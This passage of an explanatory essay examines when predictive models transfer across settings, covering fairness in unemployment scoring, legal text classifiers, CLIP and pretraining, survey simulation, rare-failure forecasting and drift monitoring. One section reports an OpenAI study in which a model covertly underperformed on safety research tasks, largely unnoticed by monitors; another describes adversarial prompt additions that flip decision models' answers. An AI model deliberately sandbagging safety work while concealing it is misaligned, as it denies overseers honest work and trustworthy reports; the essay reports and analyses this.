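Even an accurate prediction of the right target doesn't determine what to do. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) compares two public employment services that predict long-term unemployment. In Flanders, Belgium, caseworkers use the scores to contact high-risk people first. Austria's service planned to concentrate its support on a middle group of jobseekers, those with neither good prospects over the next six months nor bad prospects over the next two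 years.

A jobseeker with a mistakenly high risk score would get an early call in Flanders but lose support in Austria. If a model overstated the risk for women, it would therefore favour them in Flanders and harm them in Austria. So we can't tell whether the model is fair to women by auditing its predictions alone.

Both agencies could use the same calibrated probabilities, but neither policy follows from them. Austria's plan assumes that training does little for people with the worst prospects, and the Flemish approach makes sense only if early contact helps them at least somewhat. Both claims are about the effects of help, which a forecast of unemployment doesn't measure.

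Zezulka and Genin tested these policies in a simulation, using Swiss records from 2003 on about 100,000 jobseekers, some of whom had joined one of six types of programme. Withholding training from the highest-risk people was no more efficient than giving them priority. Choosing programmes by their estimated effect on each person gave lower and more equal unemployment than choosing by risk. In the records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. Requiring the risk predictions to meet two common standards of fairness between men and women made the policies less effective at closing this gap. The results depend on estimates of what each programme does, which come from records and not from a trial. The simulation also assumes that caseworkers follow the scores, and in the pilot study described earlier they mostly didn't.

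### How well do models transfer?

The cases so far show how reuse can go wrong, but not how often, because people choose such cases for their failures. A few studies have moved many models between settings and measured the results, whether good or bad.

In *Lex Rosetta*, Savelka, Westermann and colleagues (2021) collected 807 court and agency decisions from seven countries in six languages, divided into eight parts, two of them American. Lawyers and law students marked which sentences gave the background, which the analysis and which the outcome. The researchers then trained models to label the sentences, using a system that converts sentences with similar meanings into similar numbers, even when they are in different languages. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of labels that are right with the share of relevant sentences found. The middle column is an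 average over the eight parts.

| Training data | All sentences | Outcome sentences in German decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (random labels in the right proportions) | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| One other part | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| The seven other parts | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The same part | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| All eight parts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Models trained on one of the eight parts and tested on another beat random labels in 54 of 56 pairings. Training on all seven other parts worked better than training on the best single one for seven of the eight test parts, and came close to local training. This is good evidence that models trained on some legal systems can work on others, at least when a trained reader can find the answer in the text.

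The last column shows a nearly complete failure to identify outcome sentences. German and Polish decisions state the outcome first, while the others state it at the end, and the models had learned to rely on that final position. Outcome sentences make up only about 3% of the German text, so the model trained on the seven other parts still scored 0.90 on German decisions overall. A lawyer could use that model to find a German court's reasoning, since it scored 0.95 on analysis sentences, but a researcher could not use it to count who won. Adding German decisions to the training data solved most of the problem.

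Models of how people choose between gambles have had more mixed results. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) trained several models on an online dataset of nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries to predict what share of people would pick each one, then tested them without retraining on 180 pairs from a different experiment with 686 people. The best model on the original data was a flexible neural network called a mixture of theories. Its average squared error rose from 0.0114 on that data to 0.0943 on the new data, which corresponds to a rise in typical error from about 11 percentage points to 31. It also did worse at predicting individual choices in the new experiment than always predicting 50% would have done.

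Seror's own model, which only learns how to weigh 12 simple rules such as "avoid the worst outcome", went from 0.0117 to 0.0148. A test with shuffled answers suggests that flexibility matters, since the mixture of theories could fit much of this noise and the rule model almost none. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because another neural network, which maps the lotteries directly to a choice, went only from 0.0134 to 0.0173.

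Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, help explain when flexible models fail. They predicted the guaranteed sum people would value as much as a given lottery, training models on some groups of people and testing them on others. Flexible algorithms slightly outperformed economic theories within most groups. On new groups, the error of cumulative prospect theory, a leading economic theory, was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same lotteries, so the flexible models had trouble mainly with unfamiliar lotteries rather than unfamiliar people.

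A model without a theory can also transfer well if the new task is similar enough to the original. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people to make up random-looking sequences of eight coin flips and recorded in a table how often each sequence occurred. They then used the table to predict sequences with other symbols or lengths. Psychological theories improved on guessing by at most 20% as much as the table did.

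### The case against moving models

Some critics object to moving models between social settings at all. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this practice the "Portability Trap". Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and the same software can be fitted to data on reoffending, loan default or bad employees. But what counts as fair depends on the setting. Wrongly passing a candidate at résumé screening leads to one extra interview, while wrongly flagging a defendant in a court's risk assessment can keep that person in jail. The paper adds that local concerns may differ too much for a system to move even from one court to another.

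They also criticise the usual mathematics of transfer for leaving out what people do with the predictions, since it represents a change of setting as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. A tool might be expected to produce a small racial disparity if judges follow its thresholds, but that expectation no longer holds if judges follow them only sometimes, or depart from them more often for one group. This criticism seems right, and the two conditions have the same limit. A court can use them to judge whether to expect the same accuracy, but not whether its use of the predictions will be just.

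Models used by institutions can sometimes be moved to new places. The legal models lost a moderate amount of performance when moved between countries, and Epic's second sepsis model ranked patients well at all four health systems, although each had tuned it first. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) therefore overstate the general rule when they write, in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, that a model used by an institution "is not transferable". They draw on 15 years of work on models for governments, and they compare moving a model to transplanting an organ without checking the recipient's immune system. They make an exception for very abstract features, such as those that general-purpose language models learn.

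Another of their own principles, that a model only has to be better than what the organisation does now, weakens the claim. A borrowed model that has lost some accuracy can still pass that test. This matters most for small organisations, such as rural hospitals, which have too few cases to train a good model alone. The results for all eight parts of Lex Rosetta suggest that even an organisation with its own data can gain from adding data from others.

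Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticize a narrower practice they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction is used to make decisions about that person. After reviewing 387 reports and other documents, they studied eight such systems and found at least some evidence of the same seven flaws in each. Three of the flaws are a mismatch between what the model predicts and what the decision is meant to achieve, differences between training and deployment, and a gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to improve it. The other four are limits on how well people's lives can be predicted, unequal performance between groups, inadequate means of contesting decisions, and incentives to game the system. They conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before using them.

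Wang, Kapoor and colleagues accept that the alternatives to machine learning are also flawed, since human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and official rules are often crude. But they argue that a well-designed points formula, simple enough to work out by hand, is often about as accurate as machine learning. That is a good argument for simple rules, which are easier to explain and contest. A points formula from another county still has the problem of transfer, because it depends on the new county having the same target and the same kind of people as its designers had.

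The demand that a developer or agency justify reusing a model is more persuasive than a ban on reuse would be. The developer or agency can usually get the evidence more easily than a defendant or a tenant can, and accuracy in the original use is not enough evidence. The amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes. Offering extra tutoring to the wrong student wastes a few hours, so a college can reasonably try a borrowed model sooner than a court can.

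### Shared models and shared mistakes

Sharing a model has another drawback, which doesn't appear in any single user's error rate. The lender's original model wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who would have repaid. If three lenders in a town each have this error rate, and the same 900 customers who would have repaid apply to all three, each lender wrongly refuses 90 of them.

| | Independent mistakes | Same model |
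|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 270 | 270 |
| People refused at least once | about 244 | 90 |
| People refused by all three | about 1 | 90 |

When lenders share a model, fewer people are refused at least once, but those who are can't get a loan from any of those lenders. In general, if each of k decision-makers wrongly refuses a share q of good applicants, the share refused by all of them is qᵏ when their mistakes are independent and q when they use the same model on the same data. Real lenders fall in between, because even separate models rely on similar credit files.

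Shared mistakes are also harder to discover. A lender that approves people the others refuse will learn whether they repay, but if all three refuse the same people, nobody finds out. The lenders are at risk too. If the model underestimates defaults among hotel staff, all three will lose money at once in a bad tourist season.

But one shared model is easier to audit than three, and a single correction reaches every user. Shared mistakes also do less harm to individuals when only one organization makes a decision about each person. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, but a patient with sepsis is normally in only one of them. Shared mistakes matter most for jobs, loans and housing, where people who are refused once usually try elsewhere.

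### Could the lender's model screen tenants?

Suppose a landlord asks to buy the lender's scores. All five parts of the landlord's decision differ from the lender's, even though the model has an AUROC of 0.87, is well calibrated, and concerns people who may not pay what they owe.

Tenants include students and newcomers to the country who have never applied for a loan, so they may overlap poorly with the applicants in the training data. The model was trained to predict whether someone would fall 90 days behind on a loan, but the landlord cares about unpaid rent, and many people who are short of money will pay the rent first. The model uses an applicant's income but not the rent, and a salary that covers a small flat may not cover a large one. A refused applicant now misses out on a home instead of a loan. The landlord also has different costs from the lender, and other options, such as asking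 for a larger deposit or a guarantor.

The threshold formula can account only for the change in costs, and using it requires the probability of unpaid rent, which the model doesn't give. The landlord could try to estimate that probability from past tenants. Suppose the lender scores 1,000 of them, 30 of whom stopped paying, and its 20% threshold flags 15 of those 30 and 145 of the other 970. The positive predictive value is then 9%, compared with 44% for loans.

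Suppose also that accepting a tenant who stops paying costs the landlord $6,000 more than refusing that tenant, and that turning away a good tenant costs $600 in lost rent. The formula then gives a threshold of 600/6,600, or about 9%, so refusing the flagged group is only slightly better than accepting them. The landlord would save 15 × $6,000 = $90,000 and lose 145 × $600 = $87,000, a gain of $3,000 on 1,000 tenants.

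That calculation leaves out the 145 people who would have paid and now have to look for another home. If a refusal costs each of them more than about $21, the total harm exceeds the landlord's gain. If other landlords buy the same scores, they will refuse many of the 145 too.

The lender should therefore not sell the scores as a tenant screen, even if the law allows it. A landlord with enough records could train a model to predict unpaid rent, with the rent as one of the inputs, and test whether adding the loan score improves the predictions. That would be a new model for a different question, so the loan score's accuracy on loans would not be evidence that it works.

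## Does training on very broad data remove the need for the conditions?

The lender's model learned from 40,000 past loans to answer a single question. A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, websites and other text, and people then use it for questions of almost every kind. Such broad training makes fewer cases unfamiliar, but people still need to check whether new cases resemble old ones, because a score from one kind of question, or from one way of running the model, can be a poor guide to another.

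### The argument for breadth

Pretraining on much of the written record reduces the problem of overlap, because fewer kinds of case are missing from the training data. For example, a lender's own records contain no evidence about pensioners if none has ever applied, but a language model's training data contains some, because people have written a great deal about pensions, debt and old age.

The user can also describe the context in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. If the lender redefines default, it can tell a language model about the change. If the context c describes everything relevant that has changed, P(Y|X,c) stays the same even though P(Y|X) does not. A failure of contextual regularity then becomes a change in the inputs, much as it did for the lender that recorded which applicants worked in hotels.

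Describing a change to the model works only if someone knows what has changed and the model uses the description correctly. The lender can write down a new definition of default, but not how borrowers will behave in a recession that hasn't happened yet.

The strongest evidence for the power of broad training comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discusses this result in *I've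 been drinking wine in my kitchen*. None of these proofs was in any training set, because nobody had them, so a model can do more than repeat the cases it learned from.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable setting. The Riemann hypothesis means the same today as it did in 1859, so contextual regularity holds completely. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so one correct proof is enough, however many attempts failed before it. The lender, by contrast, has to wait a year to check a prediction and needs the model to be right about most applicants.

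### Had the model already seen sketches?

To measure how much broad training helps a model with cases unlike its training data, researchers have to control what that data contains. The clearest studies of this kind use pictures. Networks trained only on the photographs in ImageNet do badly on sketches of the same objects. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, a test made up of such sketches. Web-scale training may have taught CLIP to recognize objects in any style, or its training data may simply have included a lot of sketches.

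Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how close each test sketch was to its nearest match in a public collection of web images. CLIP was right about 35% of the sketches without a close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. They then removed the 8.3 million training images that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on networks trained only on ImageNet, they would have expected a model equally good at photographs to get about 14% of the sketches right.

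Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's success. But when the researchers removed a sketch of a dog because it resembled a test image, they left in sketches of other animals, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed a whole style of image from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They used it to find about 11 million renditions still in a training set from the 2023 study. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested each model on both styles.

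| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because their training sets differ only in the 13 million swapped images. The swap more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. On most tests of renditions, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on an equally large web sample, whether the sets held 4 million or 57 million images. This trend may not continue for current models, which train on far more data, though nothing in the results suggests that it would stop.

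Broader training data helped CLIP handle more kinds of images, but it still did worse on images unlike those it had trained on. The photograph-only model learned something about renditions, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization? (2025)* found that training on a wider range of styles helped CLIP with a new style, but a model that had seen similar pictures still did better. It also mattered how close the training styles were to the new one, since sketches helped most with clip art, and clip art with sketches.

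*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You (2024)* offers the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but does not address failures caused by biases in the data for the final task. Suppose most of the lender's bad loans came from one branch, in a town whose mine had just closed. If the lender adapts a pretrained model to these loans, the model may still learn to treat the branch code as a sign of default, and keep doing so after the town recovers.

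### Tests that change one thing

TabPFN v2 applies pretraining to tables. Its developers trained it on many artificial datasets, each generated from an invented system of causes and effects. The user gives it old rows with answers and new rows without them, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, on nine datasets from benchmarks by Liu and colleagues and by Gardner and colleagues.

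Without a shift, TabPFN v2 averaged 82.7% accuracy across the nine datasets and XGBoost 82.5%. With a shift, XGBoost did better, and its lead was larger under concept shift than under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the larger lead.

The result is unsurprising, because TabPFN v2 could not have learned what a degree is worth in Puerto Rico from invented tables, which contain no facts about the world, or from Californian census records. A language model may have been trained on text about wages there, so this is a weak test of what training on broad text can do. TabPFN v2 also became less accurate when the records themselves changed. When 40% of the columns were missing, its accuracy on yes-or-no tasks fell from 85% to 73%, compared with a fall from 87% to 76% for CatBoost, another tree-based method.

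A model can do badly on a new type of question even when the cases stay the same. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, tested their own small decision model, a language model that chooses from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. It first scored 41% on a set of questions about mazes and simple maps, where always giving the same answer would score 34%. It did no better than chance when the researchers wrote a maze in JSON, a common data format, instead of drawing it with text characters. After they trained it on 60,200 fresh questions of the same types, its overall score rose to 84% and its score on the JSON version rose to 94%.

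To see what the model had learned, they asked it two questions about the shortest route through each of 300 mazes. The first was which of five bands the route's length fell into, a type of question the model had trained on. The second was whether the length was odd or even, which was new to it. When the model chose the right band, it was right about odd or even 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

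Cheng, Dai and Sun conclude that the model recognises the band without working out the distance. A rough estimate of the distance would produce the same result, because it can be accurate enough to identify the band but not to tell odd from even. If the mazes allow only horizontal and vertical steps, the model could have told odd from even more easily from the positions of the start and the goal, which settle the answer whatever the walls look like, but it had not learned to do this either.

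The same benchmark also provides evidence in favour of breadth, because two strong general models did better on question types that were new to them than a small specialist model did on familiar ones. GPT-5.6 scored 90% on a sample of the benchmark and Claude Opus 5 scored 89%, while the small model needed special training to reach 84%. Breadth is not the only difference, since the larger models also wrote out hundreds of words or symbols of reasoning per question. Some other general-purpose models did much worse, with the lowest scoring 43%.

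A drawback of supplying context in the prompt is that details that don't affect the right answer can still change the model's choice. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Jev, a commercial decision model. On a question about climate ethics, Jev gave the right option a probability of 97%. When the researchers added a sentence about consequences for later generations, which didn't change the right answer, Jev switched to a wrong option, giving it a probability of 54%.

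An automated search tested up to 64 such additions per question on each of four decision systems, to find one that produced a wrong answer fixed in advance. Depending on the system, it succeeded for 61% to 73% of the questions that the system had first answered correctly. For 91.6% of a sample of 250 successful additions, most human judges agreed that the addition sounded natural and gave no good reason to change the answer.

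These are worst-case figures. A single neutral sentence, written without knowledge of the chosen wrong answer, led to that answer only 2% to 8% of the time, which is a better guide to the effect of ordinary clutter in a prompt. The worst-case figures matter when someone has a reason to search for wording that works, such as a loan applicant who can keep rewording an application until a model approves it. At least three of the four systems were small, so the strongest models may be harder to mislead.

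### New people or new questions?

Researchers can use opinion surveys to test a model separately on new people and new questions, by hiding either from the model. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used the answers of 68,846 Americans to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. Their model uses a language model to turn the wording of each question into numbers, and learns further numbers for each respondent and each year. They hid some answers and tested how well the model predicted them.

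| Hidden answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scattered individual answers | 0.868 |
| All answers to a question in a particular year | 0.862 |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 |

The model had other answers from the same respondents in all three tests, so the drop to 0.701 came from the new questions. With RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, the score for new questions was only 0.573. Better pretraining therefore seems to help with new questions, but it didn't come close to making up for the missing answers.

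In the second row, a question was missing for a whole year, but the model still had the same people's answers to other questions from that year. The lender has nothing comparable for next year's applicants, so the result doesn't show that the passage of time hardly matters.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested new populations in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, using the World Values Survey. They trained language models to predict what share of people in a given country would choose each answer to a survey question. The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. The table gives the scores of one model, Vicuna1.5-13B, before and after this training. A score of 1 means the predicted shares match the real ones exactly.

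| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.756 | 0.869 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.744 | 0.781 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.738 | 0.781 |

Before training, the two sets of questions were about equally hard for the model. Training then raised its score in the African countries by 0.113 on the familiar questions but by only 0.037 on the new ones. On new questions, it did no better in the countries it had trained on than in those it hadn't. The other Vicuna model and two Llama models showed much the same pattern, but three Distil-Qwen models had mixed results.

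The models' scores may have dropped so little on new countries because the models made limited use of the country named in the prompt and relied mostly on how people everywhere tend to answer. When Cao and colleagues replaced that country with a random one, the score fell only from 0.869 to 0.820. The predictions also varied less between countries than real answers do.

Training on more surveys improves predictions for new questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions (2025)* reports errors 32% to 46% lower than the best alternative methods on new topics, and 39% to 42% lower on a different family of surveys. These figures compare methods on new questions, so they don't measure how much less accurate the same model is on new questions than on familiar ones.

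### The same model in a different setting

The results of the strongest models also depend on how people run them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a set-up adapted for the company's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A company that runs the model in its own software can't assume that it will get either score.

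The amount of material in the prompt can matter even more. In one test by Cheng, Dai and Sun, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 10% of questions correctly when given a whole map of 200 by 200 squares, and 98% of the same questions correctly when given only the relevant part. Some models often gave no answer when they had the whole map, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5's results on short extracts would therefore have been a poor guide to how it would do on complete files.

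Changing the stated purpose of a task can also affect performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, and about 10% when the prompt presented it as safety research. The model did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

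Here the model responded to the context in the prompt, but not in the way its users wanted. If a test were 90% capabilities research tasks and 10% safety research tasks, the model would complete about 15.4% of them. A safety team that relied on this average would expect a completion rate about 1.5 times the one it got. The team could not have predicted this from tests of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of task.

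### From tests to deployment

A tester can't try a general-purpose model in every setting where people will use it. Even a test in the right setting can miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

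Both conditions can hold in this example. The test prompts can be a fair sample of the prompts in use and still be too few to rule out rare failures. If a model passes a million independent tests, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses could still produce about 30,000 failures.

One way to learn more from the same tests is to measure how close the model came to failing on each prompt. A method by Jones and colleagues (2025) takes the highest of these risk scores and extends their pattern to rarer prompts. If S(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk score above τ, the method assumes that for high scores

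$$\log S(\tau)\approx a\tau+b$$

where a and b come from a straight line fitted to the highest test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on eleven language models, using real prompts that carried a "toxic" label and scoring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven. This can happen when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the more common kinds. The prompts in this experiment were unusually provocative, so the size of the errors may be different in ordinary use.

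Unlimited test data would solve the problem of rare prompts but not the problem of new settings. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could conclude from complete knowledge of an AI system's behaviour in one environment. They assume that the system takes whichever decision is best according to its internal model of causes and effects, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the observed environment.

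One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all 40 of them, and B works for 20. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how A or B would work in the other 60 patients once their blood pressure improves.

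Among the 40 patients, A has 20 more successes than B. If the system's internal model implies that only B would work for the other 60, A ends up 40 successes behind. If it implies that only A would work for them, A ends up 80 ahead. Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where the new setting fixes one variable at the value z and the treatment doesn't affect that variable, the observer can rule out B if and only if

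$$P_A(\text{success},z)-P_B(\text{success},z)>1-P(z)$$

The left-hand side is A's advantage among the cases seen at z, as a share of all cases. The right-hand side is the share of cases not seen at z. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and that A worked for 80 of them and B for 40. The advantage of 0.4 would then exceed 0.1, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose B.

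Bellot and colleagues give a reason to value breadth. They prove that an observer who sees a system act competently in several relevant environments can set tighter limits on what it will do in a new one, because fewer internal models fit all the evidence. But the observer also needs to know what the system is trying to achieve. If its goal may be unrelated to the outcome the observer measures, the observer can't use past behaviour to set any limit on its next decision. OpenAI's result suggests this is a practical concern, since a model with ethical doubts about a task may not be aiming for the highest grade.

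The observer must also know how the new setting differs. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change cannot rule out any decision, however much data there is. This is a worst-case result, and a real system may well behave more regularly. Still, a lender has relevant evidence if it expects interest rates to rise by two points and has watched its model through a similar rise, but its records give it no guarantee if it knows only that the economy will be different.

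## How can one tell whether the conditions hold?

Some failures of the two conditions show up in documents before the model scores its first new case, and others show up in the inputs as they arrive. But if new borrowers start to repay differently from past borrowers who gave the same answers on the form, the lender can learn this only from outcomes, which take a year to arrive.

### Comparing the two settings

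Checking contextual regularity mostly means reading documents and asking people, because data alone can't show what a field means. An income of 2,300 a month looks the same in a file whether it is gross or net. Before the lender moves abroad, someone should compare the question, the definition of the answer, how staff record each field, who applies, and how the lender uses the score. The details below are invented.

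| | At home | Second country | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this person default within 12 months? | The same | Nothing |
| Default | 90 days behind | 90 days behind, but people who lose their job can pause payments for three months | Record pauses and follow those loans for longer |
| Income | Gross, from payslips | Net, as stated by the applicant | Ask for payslips |
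| Missed payments | Past two years | Past five years | Ignore entries older than two years |
| Applicants | 20% self-employed, no pensioners | 60% self-employed, 10% pensioners | Recalculate the error for the new mix, and treat pensioners as unknown |
| Action | Refuse, or lend at one rate | Refuse, or lend at a rate that rises with the score | Keep to one rate at first |
| Bankruptcy law | Strict | Gentler on debtors | Wait for local outcomes |

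The default row shows why comparing wording isn't enough. A borrower who loses a job in month eight and stops paying is a defaulter by month 12 at home, but abroad the same borrower is on a payment pause until month 11 and counts as a success. The lender can correct the income and missed-payment fields with a new form and a few lines of code, but it can learn how much the bankruptcy law matters only from local loans.

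A comparison like this can miss differences that nobody thought to list. Head office may not know how a branch actually fills in the form, so it helps to ask the staff who do it. The comparison still takes little work, and it would have revealed one problem with Epic's first sepsis model, whose makers and outside testers defined sepsis differently.

### Tests that match the claim

A randomly chosen test set measures how well the model works on other loans from the same years and branches. To claim that the model will work next year, the lender should test it on loans from a later period than the training data.

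A fair test of this kind needs a gap between the training data and the test data. In January 2025, the lender knows the full outcomes only of loans it made by the end of 2023. To imitate a model built then, it should train on loans up to December 2023 and test on loans from January 2025 onwards. If it also trained on the 2024 loans, the model would learn from outcomes that nobody knew in January 2025, and the test would probably make it look better than it is.

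To test a claim that the model works in new places, the lender can leave out one region at a time, train on the others and test on the missing one. Suppose the error rates in five such tests are 11%, 12%, 12%, 13% and 19%. The average is 13.4%, but the 19% is a better guide to how badly the model could do in a sixth region. Results from five regions of one country are still weak evidence about a second country with its own bankruptcy law.

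In a silent trial, the model scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering such trials for medical devices that use generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The idea appears in an August 2026 discussion paper, which imposes no requirements.

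A silent trial can reveal leakage. If the lender's model relied on the date of the last call from debt collectors, the lender would notice within a day that almost no new applicants had high scores.

Selective labels remain a problem in a silent trial, because loan officers still refuse some applicants. To get a full set of outcomes, the lender would have to approve everyone for a while, or approve a random sample of those it would normally refuse. A silent trial also can't show what happens once people act on the scores. That takes an experiment, such as the cluster-randomised trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

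### What the inputs can reveal

Once the model is in use, the lender has new application forms long before it has new outcomes. A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a numerical field such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of applicants below each income level and finds the level where the gap between the batches is largest. With 1,000 forms in each batch, chance alone produces a gap of more than about six percentage points only 5% of the time.

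If the lender tests 12 unrelated fields this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Testing each field separately can also miss a change in how the fields are related. For example, high incomes and high debts may each be as common as before but now occur in the same people.

A classifier trained to tell old forms from new, like the one used earlier to estimate d, can detect this. If the lender tests it on 1,000 old and 1,000 new forms that it wasn't trained on, an accuracy above about 52% would be evidence of a change.

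Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods of both kinds in *Failing Loudly* (2019), using images they had altered in known ways. The best approach overall was to run both batches through a model already trained for the task and compare its outputs. Classifiers trained to tell the batches apart were more helpful for finding out what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

No test of this kind can detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. For example, a large employer might cut its salaried workers' overtime, which the form doesn't record.

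| Per 1,000 applicants | Number before | Defaults before | Number after | Defaults after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 40 | 800 | 120 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 180 |

The default rate among salaried applicants has tripled, but the forms are the same as before, and so is everything the lender can calculate from them, including the model's scores. A test on the forms designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will therefore still raise an alarm only 5% of the time, however many forms the lender collects.

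Tests can also detect changes that don't matter. With 100,000 forms in each batch, a gap of 0.6 percentage points triggers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the self-employed share of the lender's applicants rose by that much, a similar test would detect it, but the error rate would rise by only 0.12 points. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that engineers rely on measures of change in the inputs even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

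It helps to know what has changed. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that detecting a difference is not enough, and offer tools that describe it in terms people can understand. One looks for a small number of cases whose removal would make each input about equally important in both datasets. An analyst can then see what those cases have in common. Another compares typical examples, and might show that the new data contain fewer applicants of a familiar type.

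A monitor can also ignore inputs that the model doesn't use. A feature attribution is the part of a prediction that comes from one input. In a simple additive model with unrelated inputs, it is

$$\text{attribution}_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where w is the weight of the input and x̄ its average. If each missed payment adds two points to the predicted risk and the average applicant has missed one, an applicant who has missed four gets an attribution of six points. An input with a weight of zero always gets zero, so a change in it raises no alarm.

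*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) trains a classifier to tell old feature attributions from new ones, and reports that this is more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than comparing the data directly. But attributions also depend only on the inputs and a fixed model, so they would be the same before and after the cut in overtime.

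### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods skip the question of what has changed and estimate the model's accuracy on the new cases directly. One uses the model's own probabilities. If an applicant's score is p and the model is well calibrated, the decision is wrong with probability p when the model doesn't flag the applicant, and 1 − p when it does. The estimated error rate for n new applicants is then

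$$\hat{R}=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{\text{not flagged}}p_i+\sum_{\text{flagged}}(1-p_i)\Big]$$

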